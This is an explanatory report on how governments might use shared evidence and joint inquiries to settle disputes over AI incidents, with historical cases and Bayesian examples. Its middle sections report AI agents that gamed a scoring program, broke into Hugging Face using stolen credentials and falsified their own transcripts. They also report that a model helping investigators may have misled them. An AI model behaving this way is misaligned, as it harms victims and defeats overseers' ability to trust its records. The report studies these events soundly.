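The possibility of forgery changes the result considerably. The ratio of ten would arise if such account records turned up in half of the cases where X was guilty and in one in twenty where it was innocent. If there were also a one-in-ten chance that the real attacker had framed an innocent X by planting the records, they would turn up in 14.5 per cent of innocent cases. The ratio would then fall to about 3.4, and the final probability that X was guilty would fall from 0.87 to 0.69.

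Two governments can also apply the rule correctly to the same evidence and disagree. If X's ally starts with a 0.05 probability that X is guilty, the tool and the original account records raise it only to about 0.44. The ally would still think X probably innocent, while the accuser, at 0.87, would think X probably guilty. A joint review could get them to agree on how strong each clue is, but their different starting points come from years of dealing with X.

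### The Hugging Face investigations

OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings and discovered that they were investigating the same attack. OpenAI's technical report says that on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The companies had collected their records separately, so the matches were much stronger evidence than either company's records alone.

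OpenAI announced its agents' involvement the next day. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* said that OpenAI supplied the part that Hugging Face couldn't. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, said that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. In such a crisis, the two companies might not have felt free to compare credentials.

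OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which evaluates the dangers of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

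OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of its scope and terms. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' recorded reasoning. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report said otherwise. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stood by its findings.

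The investigators worked mainly with a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. At first OpenAI supplied only about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added a broader set of 1,196, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators could request more data and question OpenAI's researchers, but they could not search the company's systems themselves.

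METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Many had received test problems that were impossible to solve as intended, and they began looking for ways to fool the program that would score their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this program worked. Hugging Face, working from the victim's side, had inferred that they wanted to steal the test solutions. Both explanations involve cheating, but the difference shows that a victim can easily misread an attacker's purpose even with a detailed record of its actions.

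METR could not explain why many agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July, or rule out that other models played a small role. Most transcripts were missing some of the agent's activity. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, and in one case its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. METR said it could not rule out that the model had misled it on purpose.

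In a dispute between governments, an accuser would be unlikely to accept an analysis by the suspect's own model, but other models can cause problems too. Hugging Face found that commercial models' safety rules blocked them from processing its attack logs, so it ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. A joint team would need to agree on which model to use and how many of its conclusions humans should check.

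### When the logs are false

The agents also tampered with their own transcripts. They developed a way to make a log show one command while the computer ran another. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined. In one test, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST" instead.

All the false entries METR found were small, obvious experiments. The transcripts showed the agents' preparations, and the agents seemed uninterested in disguising their recorded reasoning. METR thought large-scale falsification would probably have left some intermediate attempts behind, but acknowledged that the most successful tampering might be undetectable from a transcript.

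The chain of custody, meaning the record of who has held a piece of evidence and whether anyone could have altered it, was also incomplete. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained powers over the system that would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. METR considered significant changes unlikely because it saw no successful deletions and little reason for the agents to attempt them, but its transcripts did not cover that period.

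A review can reduce the problem of falsified logs by comparing logs that different parties hold. When an agent falsifies its transcript at OpenAI, that does not change Hugging Face's records of the same command. Cryptographic protection can also reveal later edits, but it cannot correct an entry that was false when recorded.

The motive for tampering also matters. METR found that, wherever the agents explained their tampering, they wanted to trick the automated scoring program. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents had tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs, which could suggest that they were hiding from human investigators. A government that read only the news report could easily mistake cheating in a test for a state's attempt to hide its responsibility.

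### Why intent is hardest to prove

Transcripts can show what an agent was trying to achieve, but a state's responsibility usually depends on what people wanted or knew. The best evidence to start with is the instructions the agent was given. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were instructed to attack only a test program, through one specified weakness, which supports OpenAI's statement that it did not intend the break-in.

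Instructions can also contain lies. The hackers in Anthropic's 2025 case gave Claude a cover story about security testing. If such a conversation reached a joint review, the accused government could cite it as proof of an innocent purpose. The hackers' conduct gave them away. According to Anthropic, humans approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Each approval is evidence of a human decision, and a system like exploit_agent, which attacks without asking anyone, leaves less of this evidence.

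Toleration is even harder to judge. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in its research systems. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test but advised that they did not need to stop it. OpenAI shut down a compromised system on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. It later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. If OpenAI had been a state laboratory, the victim's government might have called this toleration, while the laboratory would have called it a mistake. Investigators would need staff messages and interviews about the alerts to decide which it was, and METR's terms did not cover either source.

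A model's training can matter too. OpenAI says it trained the main model to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record incidents systematically and investigate how training and working conditions gave rise to agents' "motives", ideally with independent researchers. Such an investigation could show that a developer was careless, but not that a government wanted the attack.

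An intercepted call or a well-placed informant might reveal an order directly. The accuser could lose the source by disclosing either, so it may offer only a summary and a level of confidence. The accused government can then say that the accuser misunderstood or invented the evidence, and reviewers who have not seen the original cannot tell who is right.

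## Why might shared evidence calm a crisis, and why might it fail?

Shared evidence may calm a crisis because it lets governments learn things they can't credibly tell each other. A guilty government and an innocent one will both deny an attack, so a denial gives the accuser little reason to change its mind. An investigator who can check the records independently may be more convincing, as long as the accuser trusts the investigator. Most of the theory behind these claims comes from research on war and mediation, and only partly fits AI incidents.

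### Why governments don't believe each other

War is costly, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from finding it. In his example, two states dispute $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gives them more than that. But if both are certain of victory, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

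The two states could correct this mistake by comparing what they know about their armies. They don't, Fearon argues, because each has reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength or determination to win concessions. It may also hide its strength to protect a surprise attack, or hide its willingness to fight so that it doesn't look like the aggressor.

Announcements alone don't solve the problem. If a state always took less territory when its neighbour announced that it would fight, the neighbour would announce this whether or not it was true. Knowing this, the first state would learn nothing from the announcement. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German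 leaders paid little attention.

Denials of responsibility have the same weakness. In the invented port case, B would deny any link to the shipping broker whether or not he worked for its navy. China gave nearly identical replies to very different accusations about Artex, and these are also hard to interpret because either a guilty or an innocent government could have given them.

A signal is more convincing if a liar would have too much to lose by sending it. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, signing an alliance and making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. Some of these signals increase the risk of war. Opening records to a rival's investigators could be a safer signal. The accused state would give up some secrets whether or not it was guilty, but a guilty state would also risk exposure. This works only if the state can't remove incriminating evidence from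 the records first.

Fearon also draws a parallel with lawsuits. Economists first explained costly trials by saying that the two sides expected different verdicts, and later traced those expectations to what each side privately knew about the strength of its case. A joint review is a little like the stage of a lawsuit when the parties must show each other their documents.

Evidence can't remove every cause of war that Fearon describes. Two states may know all the facts and still be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement, which he calls a commitment problem. Even if reviewers prove that the crane collision was an accident and B promises to control its agents better, C may expect B to have far more powerful agents in two years and doubt that B will keep its promise then. C may therefore prefer to act while it still can.

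In a strict theory of rational choice, people with the same information should reach the same estimates. Fearon would attribute the gap between the estimates of state X's accuser and its ally, in the earlier worked example, either to information that one side hasn't shared or to the limits of human reasoning. A review can help mainly with the unshared information.

### What a go-between can add

A mediator who relies entirely on what the two sides say can't achieve anything they couldn't achieve by talking directly. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, proved this for a broad class of crises where the uncertainty is about how much each side would suffer in a war.

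Their simplest example involves two countries dividing a territory. One makes a demand, and the other accepts it or fights. Suppose the country making the demand has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war, and that fighting would cost it the equivalent of 10 per cent of the territory's value. That country doesn't know whether war would cost its opponent 10 per cent or 50 per cent, and thinks the two equally likely.

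The country can safely demand half the territory, because even an opponent with low costs expects only 50 per cent from a war (60 minus 10) and will accept. If the country demands 90 per cent, an opponent with high costs will still accept, because it expects only 10 per cent from fighting, but an opponent with low costs will go to war. The larger demand gives the country an even chance of getting 90 per cent or fighting a war worth 30, for an average of 60. That is better than a certain 50, so the country makes the larger demand, and war breaks out half the time.

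The opponent with high costs has reason to pretend its costs are low, because the demand would then fall from 90 per cent to 50. It has the same reason to deceive a mediator who will pass the message on. If the mediator is likely to distort or withhold the message, the opponent may as well tell the truth, but then the other side learns nothing. Fey and Ramsay found that changing the mediator's sympathies doesn't solve this problem.

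If an honest mediator can discover the opponent's costs independently, the country making the demand can choose a demand that its opponent will accept, and the risk of war falls from one half to zero.

Fey and Ramsay distinguish between facts that outsiders can investigate, such as how much oil lies under a disputed territory, and preferences that only a leader knows. The origin of the commands that moved the cranes is more like a fact outsiders can investigate, while B's reasons for letting brokers use such agents are more like a leader's preferences. This is another reason intent will be harder to settle in a review.

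Some evidence suggests that informed mediators do better. In a 2008 analysis cited by Fey and Ramsay, Savun predicted a 1.4 per cent chance of successful mediation for mediators with no independent information and a 39.7 per cent chance for those with the most. Savun used mediators' embassies, trade and alliances with the countries in conflict to estimate how much they knew. But a major trading partner also has influence, so information may explain only part of the gap.

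They also cite a laboratory study by Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2003), in which 212 students at the University of Maryland took part in simulations based on a 1981 border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Some had no mediator, some had one who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board, and some had one who could also offer rewards and threaten punishments. Both kinds of mediator made an agreement more likely, but only the kind that could reward and punish increased the benefits students got from the outcome and shortened the crisis.

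Fey and Ramsay then examined data on 688 disputes that began between 1937 and 1984. Mediators who only carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. Fact-finding is a separate category of intervention in the data, so this result doesn't show whether inquiries work.

Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, are more optimistic about go-betweens because they assume instead that each side is unsure how much a settlement is worth to it. In their model, a mediator meets the two sides separately, helps each gradually work out that value and proposes terms. This always allows the two sides to reach an efficient settlement, meaning one that leaves no possible joint gain unused.

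A government accused of causing an AI incident could well be unsure whether it was involved. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. A government might similarly deny an attack in good faith and then learn from reviewers that one of its agencies was responsible.

### Whom the accuser would believe

Even a well-informed investigator is of little use if nobody believes the findings. In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) argued that neutrality can make this problem worse. A neutral mediator who only wants to prevent a war has a reason to tell each side that the other is determined to fight, because both may then make concessions. Each side knows this and will discount the warning. But a mediator who shares one side's aims would tell that side if its opponent were bluffing, so that side has more reason to listen when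 the mediator advises it to give way.

Kydd compares two warnings. In 1982 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Galtieri didn't believe it. Haig later acknowledged that he had sympathized with the British. In 1999 Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade for talks with Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic while Russian officials were warning of a NATO ground invasion. Milosevic accepted NATO's proposals. Kydd attributes his acceptance to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia, though he notes a rival account in which Russia had stopped siding with Milosevic and the invasion threat wasn't important.

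Too much sympathy also makes a mediator unreliable. An extremely partisan mediator would urge the side it favors to stand firm even when that side would prefer to compromise if it knew what the mediator knows. Mediators close to one side may also know little about the other, and Kydd suggests that this is why good mediators are rare.

Suppose investigators conclude that the crane collision was an accident. C would be most likely to believe this if the investigators would have been willing to blame B. If B is innocent, it might therefore benefit from accepting experts from C's closest ally, though those experts could wrongly blame it.

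Investigators have an advantage over Kydd's mediators, who can offer only their word. If investigators publish the port's logs and explain their interpretation, other specialists can check their work, whatever their motives. This helps less when the evidence is secret, because most people will never see it.

### Other governments and the public

C may also need to convince countries that aren't involved in the dispute, particularly if it wants them to support sanctions. Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006) that powerful states seek approval from the UN Security Council, even when they could use force without its help, because approval gives useful information to foreign leaders and their publics.

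Foreign leaders worry about how far a powerful state intends to go. If that state accepts delays and restrictions from an international organisation, they have some reason to think its aims are limited. Most people don't follow foreign affairs closely, so they use the organisation's approval as a shortcut for judging whether an action is justified.

Thompson argues that an organisation's approval of an action is informative when its members have widely differing interests. A coalition of like-minded states would probably have supported the action anyway, so outsiders learn little from its approval. He takes this idea from research on the US Congress, where a committee that spans the chamber's range of views gives other legislators more credible information than one made up of enthusiasts.

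Thompson and Kydd would favour different panels for the port case. C might most readily believe its own ally, while distant governments would learn more from a diverse group. A panel with members from both camps could convince both audiences if its members all agreed. If they split, B and C could each quote the members who supported its side.

Thompson's theory concerns approval for the use of force, and the Security Council could approve C's response for political reasons without establishing who attacked the port. Investigators who want to be believed on the facts may need to keep the question of who attacked separate from what C should do next.

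### A panel that may be captured

A simple calculation shows how much trust matters. Suppose C thinks there is a 0.60 probability that B attacked deliberately, and will retaliate if its estimate is above 0.50. This threshold means that C considers punishing an innocent B as bad as letting a guilty B go unpunished.

C and B agree on a panel that reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whether B is guilty or innocent. The panel clears B. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a deliberate attack is now:

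P(deliberate | cleared) = (0.60 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27

C doesn't retaliate. But suppose it had thought there was an even chance that B had captured the panel, meaning that B controlled it and that it would clear B whatever the evidence. A guilty B would then have a 0.60 chance of being cleared: 0.50 from capture, plus half of the honest panel's 0.20 error rate. An innocent B would have a 0.90 chance. The calculation becomes:

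P(deliberate | cleared) = (0.60 × 0.60) / (0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.36 / 0.72 = 0.50

C is now exactly at its threshold, and any further suspicion would lead it to retaliate. The table gives the result for other levels of suspicion.

| Chance of capture, in C's view | C's estimate of a deliberate attack after the panel clears B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.41 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 |
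| 1 | 0.60 |

The panel may have been honest in every row, but C's belief about the panel is enough to change C's decision. Legitimacy therefore has practical value even for governments that care only about the facts. Capture doesn't require bribery or threats, since Kydd's neutral mediator, who wants peace above all, might clear B whatever the logs contained.

Suspicion weakens some findings more than others. If the same panel blames B, C can be sure that the panel wasn't working for B, and C's estimate rises to 0.86 however likely C had thought capture was. Kydd refers to earlier work on biased advisers, in which advice is likewise most informative when it goes against the adviser's known bias.

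Other governments may have the opposite suspicion. Suppose a fourth government, D, puts the probability of a deliberate attack at 0.30. If D trusts the panel, a finding against B raises its estimate to 0.63. If D thinks there is an even chance that C controls the panel and would have it blame B whatever the evidence, the finding raises its estimate only to 0.39. So D may not accept a panel that C considers legitimate.

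Even a trusted panel won't always prevent retaliation. If C had started at 0.40, it would have done nothing without a review, but a finding against B would raise its estimate to 0.73 and lead it to strike. The panel's main benefit is to reduce mistakes. Starting from 0.60, C would retaliate without a review and have a 0.40 chance of punishing an innocent state. With the panel, that chance falls to 0.08, but there is a 0.12 chance that a deliberate attack goes unpunished. The total chance of a mistake therefore falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

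The calculation omits B's decision to accept the review, which may itself be informative. If innocent governments accept such reviews 90 per cent of the time and guilty ones 50 per cent, B's agreement alone lowers C's estimate of the probability that B is guilty from 0.60 to about 0.45. But a guilty government that understood this would agree too, and then obstruct the investigators. Agreement would soon become as uninformative as Fearon's announcements, unless guilty governments found it hard to get through the investigation without being exposed.

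It also leaves out much of what makes real inquiries difficult. Nobody knows that a panel is right 80 per cent of the time, and a panel that sees only the records B chooses to provide may do little more than pass on B's account. Its report may conclude that B tolerated the attack without ordering it, or that the evidence is insufficient. C's leaders may also retaliate because voters demand it, even if they privately think B is probably innocent.

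### Gaining time and saving face

A review can calm a dispute before it produces any findings. Officials get time to correct early mistakes, and public anger may fade. Sometimes a few hours are enough. In 2026, American forces were already preparing to board the Chinese ship when a closer look at the intelligence showed that it was false.

The review also gives leaders a way to back down. If C's president has blamed B on television, withdrawing the accusation could make her look weak, but it is easier to do after an outside expert reports new facts. B can pay for the damaged cranes on an expert's recommendation without appearing to give in to threats. Fey and Ramsay's theorem doesn't rule out either benefit because it concerns only what a mediator can achieve by passing on information.

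The extra time can also help a guilty government. B might offer a review to gain time to move servers, or to wait for logs to disappear or foreign support for C to weaken. On the first day, this offer may look the same as a sincere one. C could test it by asking B to give copies of specific records to a third party immediately, before they negotiate the rest of the terms of reference. A refusal wouldn't prove guilt, since an innocent government might also hesitate to share secrets, but a quick agreement would at least preserve evidence.

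Delay is more dangerous if C expects another attack. A government whose ports keep closing can't wait six months for a report, and may want B's agents disconnected during the review. B could see that demand as punishment before the review has reached a conclusion.

Leaks can undo the benefit of a face-saving inquiry. If someone leaks a draft that blames one country, another country's leaders may promise retaliation and then find it hard to back down when the final report is less certain. Investigators who fear this may put less in writing or share less with each other, which makes their report worse.

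### Experiments on public opinion

Endorsement by an international institution can change some people's opinions about the use of force. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) combined survey data with an experiment in which Americans considered a hypothetical US intervention in East Timor. Endorsement increased support among people who valued the institution giving it and among people who lacked confidence in the president.

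This fits Thompson's idea that the public treats approval as a source of information. People who distrust their president have more use for an outside opinion, while people who distrust the institution have little reason to change their minds. Similarly, a joint review that clears B might have the most influence on citizens of C who respect the investigators or doubt their own leaders, and the least on those who think the investigators are biased.

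But that is a large step from the experiment. Participants considered whether to support an intervention, which is partly a question of values. They weren't asked to decide who carried out an attack when two governments disagreed. People may react differently to an expert's factual finding, especially if it contradicts something they have believed for weeks. The experiment also measured opinions, which leaders don't always follow.

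The students in Wilkenfeld's simulations negotiated with each other, which made the study more like a crisis between governments. But their mediators had no evidence of their own to examine. Neither experiment directly tested a joint inquiry.

A better test would give all participants the same account of an AI attack and vary who attributed it: their own government, a foreign company, an allied panel, a joint team that included the accused, or nobody. Researchers could then measure what participants believed about the attack and whether they supported retaliation. *Unpacking the Cues*, by Grieco, Matsumura and Tago, is a useful model for part of this. Its survey experiment on a proposed safe zone in Syria distinguished UN backing from NATO backing, which earlier work had not done.

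Researchers should also run such a study in B, the accused country. If a finding calms people in C but enrages people in B, a survey in C alone would make the review look more successful than it was.

### Treaties that reward staged incidents

Shared evidence becomes harder to trust when a treaty gives someone a reason to fake an incident. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty that limits the computing power developers can use to train AI systems. Governments would relax the limit once they had reason to think further development was safe. One possible condition for relaxing it is a period without AI incidents. Existing AI systems would still be in use, so serious incidents would suggest governments weren't ready for more powerful ones.

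Finke points out that anyone who wanted to keep the limit could deliberately cause an incident. A country behind in AI might do this to stop its rivals from pulling further ahead, and blame one of them for the damage. Developers and governments that wanted the limit relaxed might instead conceal real incidents or describe them as ordinary software faults.

Finke also mentions a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. With so many incidents, a treaty could hardly require that there be none. Governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be to count, and would then have a new reason to argue about the severity of each one.

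Finke nevertheless rates this condition highly for how clearly governments could verify it, partly because existing liability systems can measure damage. That seems optimistic, since Finke acknowledges that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to an AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer, and a competent saboteur would try to obscure this further. Reviewers would then have to consider third countries as suspects too.

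## When has an international inquiry settled a dispute?

International inquiries helped end disputes over a Russian attack on British trawlers in 1904, a Greek invasion of Bulgaria in 1925 and a Danish warship's attack on a Scottish trawler in 1961. In all three cases, the risk of further fighting had largely passed before the investigators reported. Investigators of the 1983 attack on Korean Air Lines flight 007 got the flight recorders only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. A less formal review calmed tensions most quickly. In 2022, Poland and its allies took about a day to assess a missile that had killed two people in a Polish village.

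| Incident | Time from incident to findings | What stopped the escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Dogger Bank, 1904 | Four months | Russian pledges and the agreement to hold an inquiry |
| Greek-Bulgarian border, 1925 | About six weeks | A demand from the League of Nations to stop fighting |
| *Red Crusader*, 1961 | Ten months | A meeting at sea the next day |
| Flight 007, 1983 | Three months, then almost ten years | No single event; tension eased over several months |
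| Przewodów, 2022 | One day | Partly the assessment itself |

### The Dogger Bank trawlers

Around one in the morning on 22 October 1904, Russian battleships on their way to fight Japan fired on a fleet of about thirty British trawlers in the North Sea. The firing lasted ten to twelve minutes, killed two fishermen, wounded six and sank a boat. Russia claimed that torpedo boats had been approaching its ships, while the fishermen said they had been trawling as usual with their lights on.

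British Sea Fishing's *The Dogger Bank Incident* describes protests in Trafalgar Square and British warships shadowing the Russians down the Atlantic coast. Britain was Japan's ally, so a clash could have widened a war already under way. Russia stopped its fleet at Vigo in Spain and took the officers it thought responsible off their ships. Within a week it had also expressed regret and promised compensation. It then accepted a French suggestion of an international inquiry under the 1899 Hague Convention, and the threat of war receded.

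According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which helps states settle disputes, Britain and Russia signed the agreement on 25 November. Five admirals from the British, Russian, American, French and Austrian navies would sit in Paris. The Hague rules provided only for findings of fact, but the two governments also asked the admirals to decide who was responsible and how much blame they deserved.

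The Russian commander, Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky, was still sailing to Asia, so the commissioners worked from his written report and the testimony of other witnesses. They could check part of his account against the observations of a British steamer captain who had watched the whole squadron pass that afternoon, and the two broadly matched.

In *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (1905), the American ambassador in London sent Washington a translation of the commissioners' report, which traces a chain of mistakes. A Russian transport ship had fallen behind with engine trouble, fired on a Swedish vessel and others, and radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it "on all sides". Rozhestvensky calculated these attackers could reach him about one o'clock. Around that time his lookouts saw a green rocket, which was a signal telling the trawlers how to set their nets, and then a dark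 vessel that seemed to be approaching fast. Several Russian shells hit the Russian cruiser *Aurora*, and the commissioners thought the lookouts might originally have mistaken this ship for the enemy. Shortly before the firing, another Russian admiral had passed the same trawlers, lit up the nearest with a searchlight and sailed on.

Most of the commissioners concluded that there had been no torpedo boats, that the firing was unjustified and that Rozhestvensky was responsible. The Russian commissioner insisted that suspicious vessels had provoked the firing. But all five agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile, and that Rozhestvensky had personally tried to keep his ships from firing on boats he recognised as trawlers. They also declared that their findings did not discredit the "military qualities or the humanity" of the admiral and his men.

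This wording let Russia pay about £65,000 without accepting that its navy had disgraced itself. *The Dogger Bank Verdict* (1905), an editorial in New Zealand's Cromwell Argus, called the report a mostly fair attempt to "split the difference". The admirals had deliberated in such secrecy that even the two governments' agents did not know whether they had agreed, according to *The Dogger Bank Outrage*, a cable report in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers. This secrecy probably made it easier for the admirals to bargain over the text.

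Russia clearly wanted a way out of the dispute before the inquiry began. It was hardly able to fight a second war, and it had already expressed regret and agreed to pay compensation. But it still contested the facts. Papers Past's *North Sea Commission* records that Russia's agents argued to the end that the circumstances justified the firing, so the admirals did more than record an agreed account. The agreement to hold an inquiry mattered more for peace than the report did, because it gave the British government something to offer an angry public while the Russian fleet sailed away.

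### The Greek-Bulgarian border

In October 1925 Bulgarian border guards shot several Greek soldiers. New Histories (2011), a history magazine at the University of Sheffield, tells the popular story that a Greek soldier had chased his dog across the border and that the guards shot him and his captain. The Foundation of the Hellenic World's *The Greek-Bulgarian crisis of 1925* lists the dead as a captain and two soldiers. Bulgaria was poorly prepared to invade Greece, but Greece's dictator, Theodoros Pangalos, believed the shooting was part of a planned invasion and sent his army into Bulgaria.

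Bulgaria appealed to the League of Nations, the predecessor of the United Nations. The appeal reached Geneva on the morning of 23 October, and by one o'clock Aristide Briand, the French president of the League's Council, had sent both governments an urgent message to stop fighting. The Greek army had orders to begin a general offensive at 8.30 the next morning, according to Papers Past's *A Close Shave*, a newspaper summary of the later inquiry. EBSCO, a reference publisher, reports that the Greeks stopped attacking when they heard of Briand's demand. On 26 October the Council asked both armies to return to their own sides of the border, according to OnWar, a military history site. Three days later Greece announced that its troops had left.

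The League had stopped the fighting before it established who had started it. British, French and Italian military attachés went to the border first, where they could report on the withdrawal and collect evidence while it was fresh. A five-member commission followed, led by Sir Horace Rumbold, the British ambassador to Spain, with a French officer, an Italian officer, and two civilians, one Dutch and one Swedish. Papers Past's *Greece and Bulgaria* reports that the commission could decide who was responsible, set compensation and propose ways to prevent another clash. No Greek or Bulgarian sat on it, but both governments said in advance that they would accept the Council's decision.

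The commission presented its findings on 3 December. It blamed Bulgaria for the original incident but blamed Greece much more for invading instead of going to the League. Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary, told the Council that Greece had acted without premeditation. But he added that Greece had not needed an operation over twenty kilometres to retake one small post, according to Papers Past's *League of Nations*. The Council set compensation at 30 million leva, or about £45,000, after deducting what Bulgaria owed. Greece paid in February 1926.

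Greece was probably not yet looking for a way to end the conflict on 23 October, since its army was preparing a major attack. The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders can stop an escalation, but it was the ceasefire demand and the powerful countries behind it that did so. Rumbold's commission then dealt with the grievance that could have restarted the fighting.

Greece also had limited freedom to reject the findings. New Histories contrasts the case with Corfu two years earlier, when Italy seized the Greek island after an Italian general was killed on Greek soil. Greece had to pay Italy even though Italy was the invader, and in 1925 it had to pay again, this time as the invader. The Greeks had reason to see a double standard, and they may have paid more out of respect for British, French and Italian power than for Rumbold's reasoning.

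### The *Red Crusader*

Late on 29 May 1961 a Danish frigate, the *Niels Ebbesen*, arrested the Scottish trawler *Red Crusader* off the Faroe Islands. The Danes suspected it of fishing in waters that a 1959 agreement closed to British boats. They put an officer and a signalman on board and ordered the skipper to sail to Thorshavn for trial. He obeyed for a while, then locked up the two Danes and headed for Scotland. According to the first account given to the British parliament, recorded in Hansard (1961), the frigate fired blanks, a warning shot and finally solid shot, which holed the trawler's bows but injured nobody.

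The shooting had ended by the next afternoon, when two British naval vessels reached the scene and their officers talked to the Danish commander and the skipper. The two Danes returned to their frigate, and the trawler went home to Aberdeen. But the governments disagreed about where the trawler had been, whether it had been fishing, and whether the gunfire was justified. Denmark proposed a commission of inquiry within two weeks, and Britain accepted in principle. They did not sign the agreement until 15 November, partly because it took time to find qualified people who were willing to serve.

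Neither side had a national on the commission. Its president was Charles de Visscher, a Belgian professor, and the other members were André Gros, legal adviser to the French foreign ministry, and Captain C. Moolenburgh, the Dutch inspector-general of shipping. The UK Foreign Office's *Exchange of Notes* (1961) sets out their powers. They could decide by majority vote, even on the limits of their own authority, and would hear witnesses in private. Each government could question the other's witnesses, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Both promised to accept the findings as final.

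The commission's terms of reference covered only this incident. When a member of parliament asked for it to examine wider fishing disputes, Edward Heath, the minister responsible, replied that it had to keep to the events of May, according to Hansard's *Fishing Vessel Red Crusader Incident*. That limit helped because the commissioners could report without settling the question of fishing rights.

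The commission reported on 23 March 1962, after written arguments and a hearing of less than two weeks in The Hague. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Red Crusader Incident* summarises the findings. Radar bearings placed the trawler inside the closed waters for 14 minutes with its fishing gear not properly stowed, but there was no proof that it had fished. The skipper had broken arrest and confined the two Danes, but the commissioners found that this did not justify such violent action by the frigate's captain, who should have tried other means first. They rejected Denmark's complaint that British naval officers had interfered, and called the officers' conduct "impeccable".

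The governments published the report within a week, and Britain confirmed that it accepted the findings. They were still discussing the consequences in July, but eventually both dropped all claims and charges, according to Hansard's *Scottish Trawler Red Crusader Incident*, though each kept its own view of the law. The skipper could enter Danish waters without fear of arrest, and the trawler's owners gave up their claim for repair costs, although Denmark's agent had considered the bill reasonable.

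Hector Hughes, a British member of parliament who had pressed the government on the case from the start, complained that an "ad hoc and unsatisfactory tribunal" had done an injustice to Scottish industry and to Scotland's lawyers (Hansard, *Fishing Vessel Red Crusader Inquiry*). Neither government joined his complaint.

The parties in this case wanted a settlement anyway, more obviously than in any of the others. Denmark and Britain were NATO allies with no prospect of war, and two days after the arrest Heath told parliament that he did not want relations to suffer. The commission probably still made the final bargain easier, because it found serious fault on both sides and so left each government with a claim it could give up in exchange for the other's.

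### Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean Boeing 747 near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had drifted far off its route from Alaska to Seoul. The United States accused the Soviet Union of deliberately destroying a civilian aircraft. The Soviet government at first said only that an unidentified plane had crossed its territory and flown on towards the Sea of Japan. On 6 September it admitted that a fighter had stopped the flight, but claimed that American intelligence had used the airliner for spying.

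*The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)* (Martynov, 1992), a review of the Soviet records for the Russian foreign ministry, lists thirteen countries that announced a halt to air services with the Soviet Union for two weeks to two months. On 12 September 1983 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have asked the UN secretary-general to investigate and report within 14 days. Four days later the governing council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, told its own secretary general to investigate.

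The Soviet government told its delegates to reject any ICAO inquiry, even into technical questions, arguing that aviation law gave the task to the Soviet Union. But it invited ICAO's secretary general to visit in November and showed him material from its own investigation. It also gave him preliminary findings, which he included in his report that December.

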